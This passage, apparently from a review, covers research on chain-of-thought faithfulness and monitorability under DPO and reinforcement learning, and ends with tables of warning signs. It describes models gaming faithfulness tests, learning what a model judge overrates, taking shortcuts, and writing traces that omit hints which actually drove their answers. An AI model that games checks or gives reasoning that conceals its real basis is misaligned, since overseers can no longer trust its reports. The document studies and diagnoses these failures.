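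Preference optimisation can have the same aim. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) scores several traces per question on one faithfulness test, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest. A model could learn to pass that test without becoming more faithful, so results on tests left out of training are better evidence. Ordinary DPO on right and wrong answers neither rewards nor penalises faithfulness directly, and there is less evidence about its effects than about the effects of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

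Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models through 800 steps of RLVR. They planted hints, and a second model read each trace to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers it caught multiplied by the share of uninfluenced ones it cleared, so 70% and 80% would give 0.56. Averaged over both models, the scores changed as follows:

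| Training problems | Gain by the best point in steps 0–300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Scores often rose quickly and then levelled off, although taking the best point in the first 300 steps exaggerates the early gains. Accuracy was a poor guide to the score, and sometimes rose while the score fell. The models did worse on harder problems, and training on hard problems brought smaller gains than training on easy ones.

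A higher score on this test does not necessarily mean that the answer depends more on the trace. As the scores rose, the models paid more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the trace tended to fall. Xiong and colleagues warn that higher scores could therefore give a false sense of security. They also tested this dependence more directly by swapping the conclusion at the end of a trace and checking whether the answer followed. Results on the two tests mostly moved together for the larger model, but often diverged outside mathematics for the smaller one. The effect of RLVR also varied by task in Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' experiments.

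Rewarding faithfulness directly can backfire. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning generally made models that read images less faithful. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers with a consistent trace, training collapsed into shortcuts. *Drop the Act* (2026) reports more success with a classifier that detects from the model's internal state when it has settled on an answer. Filtering rewards with this classifier cut the text written after that point by 11% to 100%, depending on the task. The paper adds that a step written after that point can still be correct, so this kind of filter can complement a validity check but not replace it.

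### Warning signs

Each of these signs has a harmless explanation that a developer should rule out first:

| Warning sign | Property in question | What it suggests | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises but the valid share falls at the same level of difficulty | Validity | Training has rewarded wrong routes to right answers | Longer traces give raters more to object to |
| The valid share drops sharply beyond the training range | Validity | The model learned a procedure that holds only for familiar lengths | Too few solutions graded at that level |
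| The trace restates the question and declares the answer | Validity | The argument is circular | The question needs only a fact |
| Readers prefer the new traces, but blind grading finds no more valid ones | Validity | Training improved the style | The sample is too small to show a gain |
| A model judge's approval rises and that of human raters doesn't | Validity | The model has learned what the judge overrates | The raters apply a stricter rule |
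| The trace reaches one answer and the model gives another | Faithfulness | The answer came from somewhere else | A copying slip |
| The answer stays the same without the trace | Faithfulness | The model wrote the trace after settling on the answer | The problem is easy |
| The answer survives an inserted error | Faithfulness | The model ignores what it wrote | It noticed the error and corrected it |
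| The answer follows a hint that the trace never mentions | Faithfulness | The trace leaves out a cause of the answer | The answer would have changed on a second attempt anyway |
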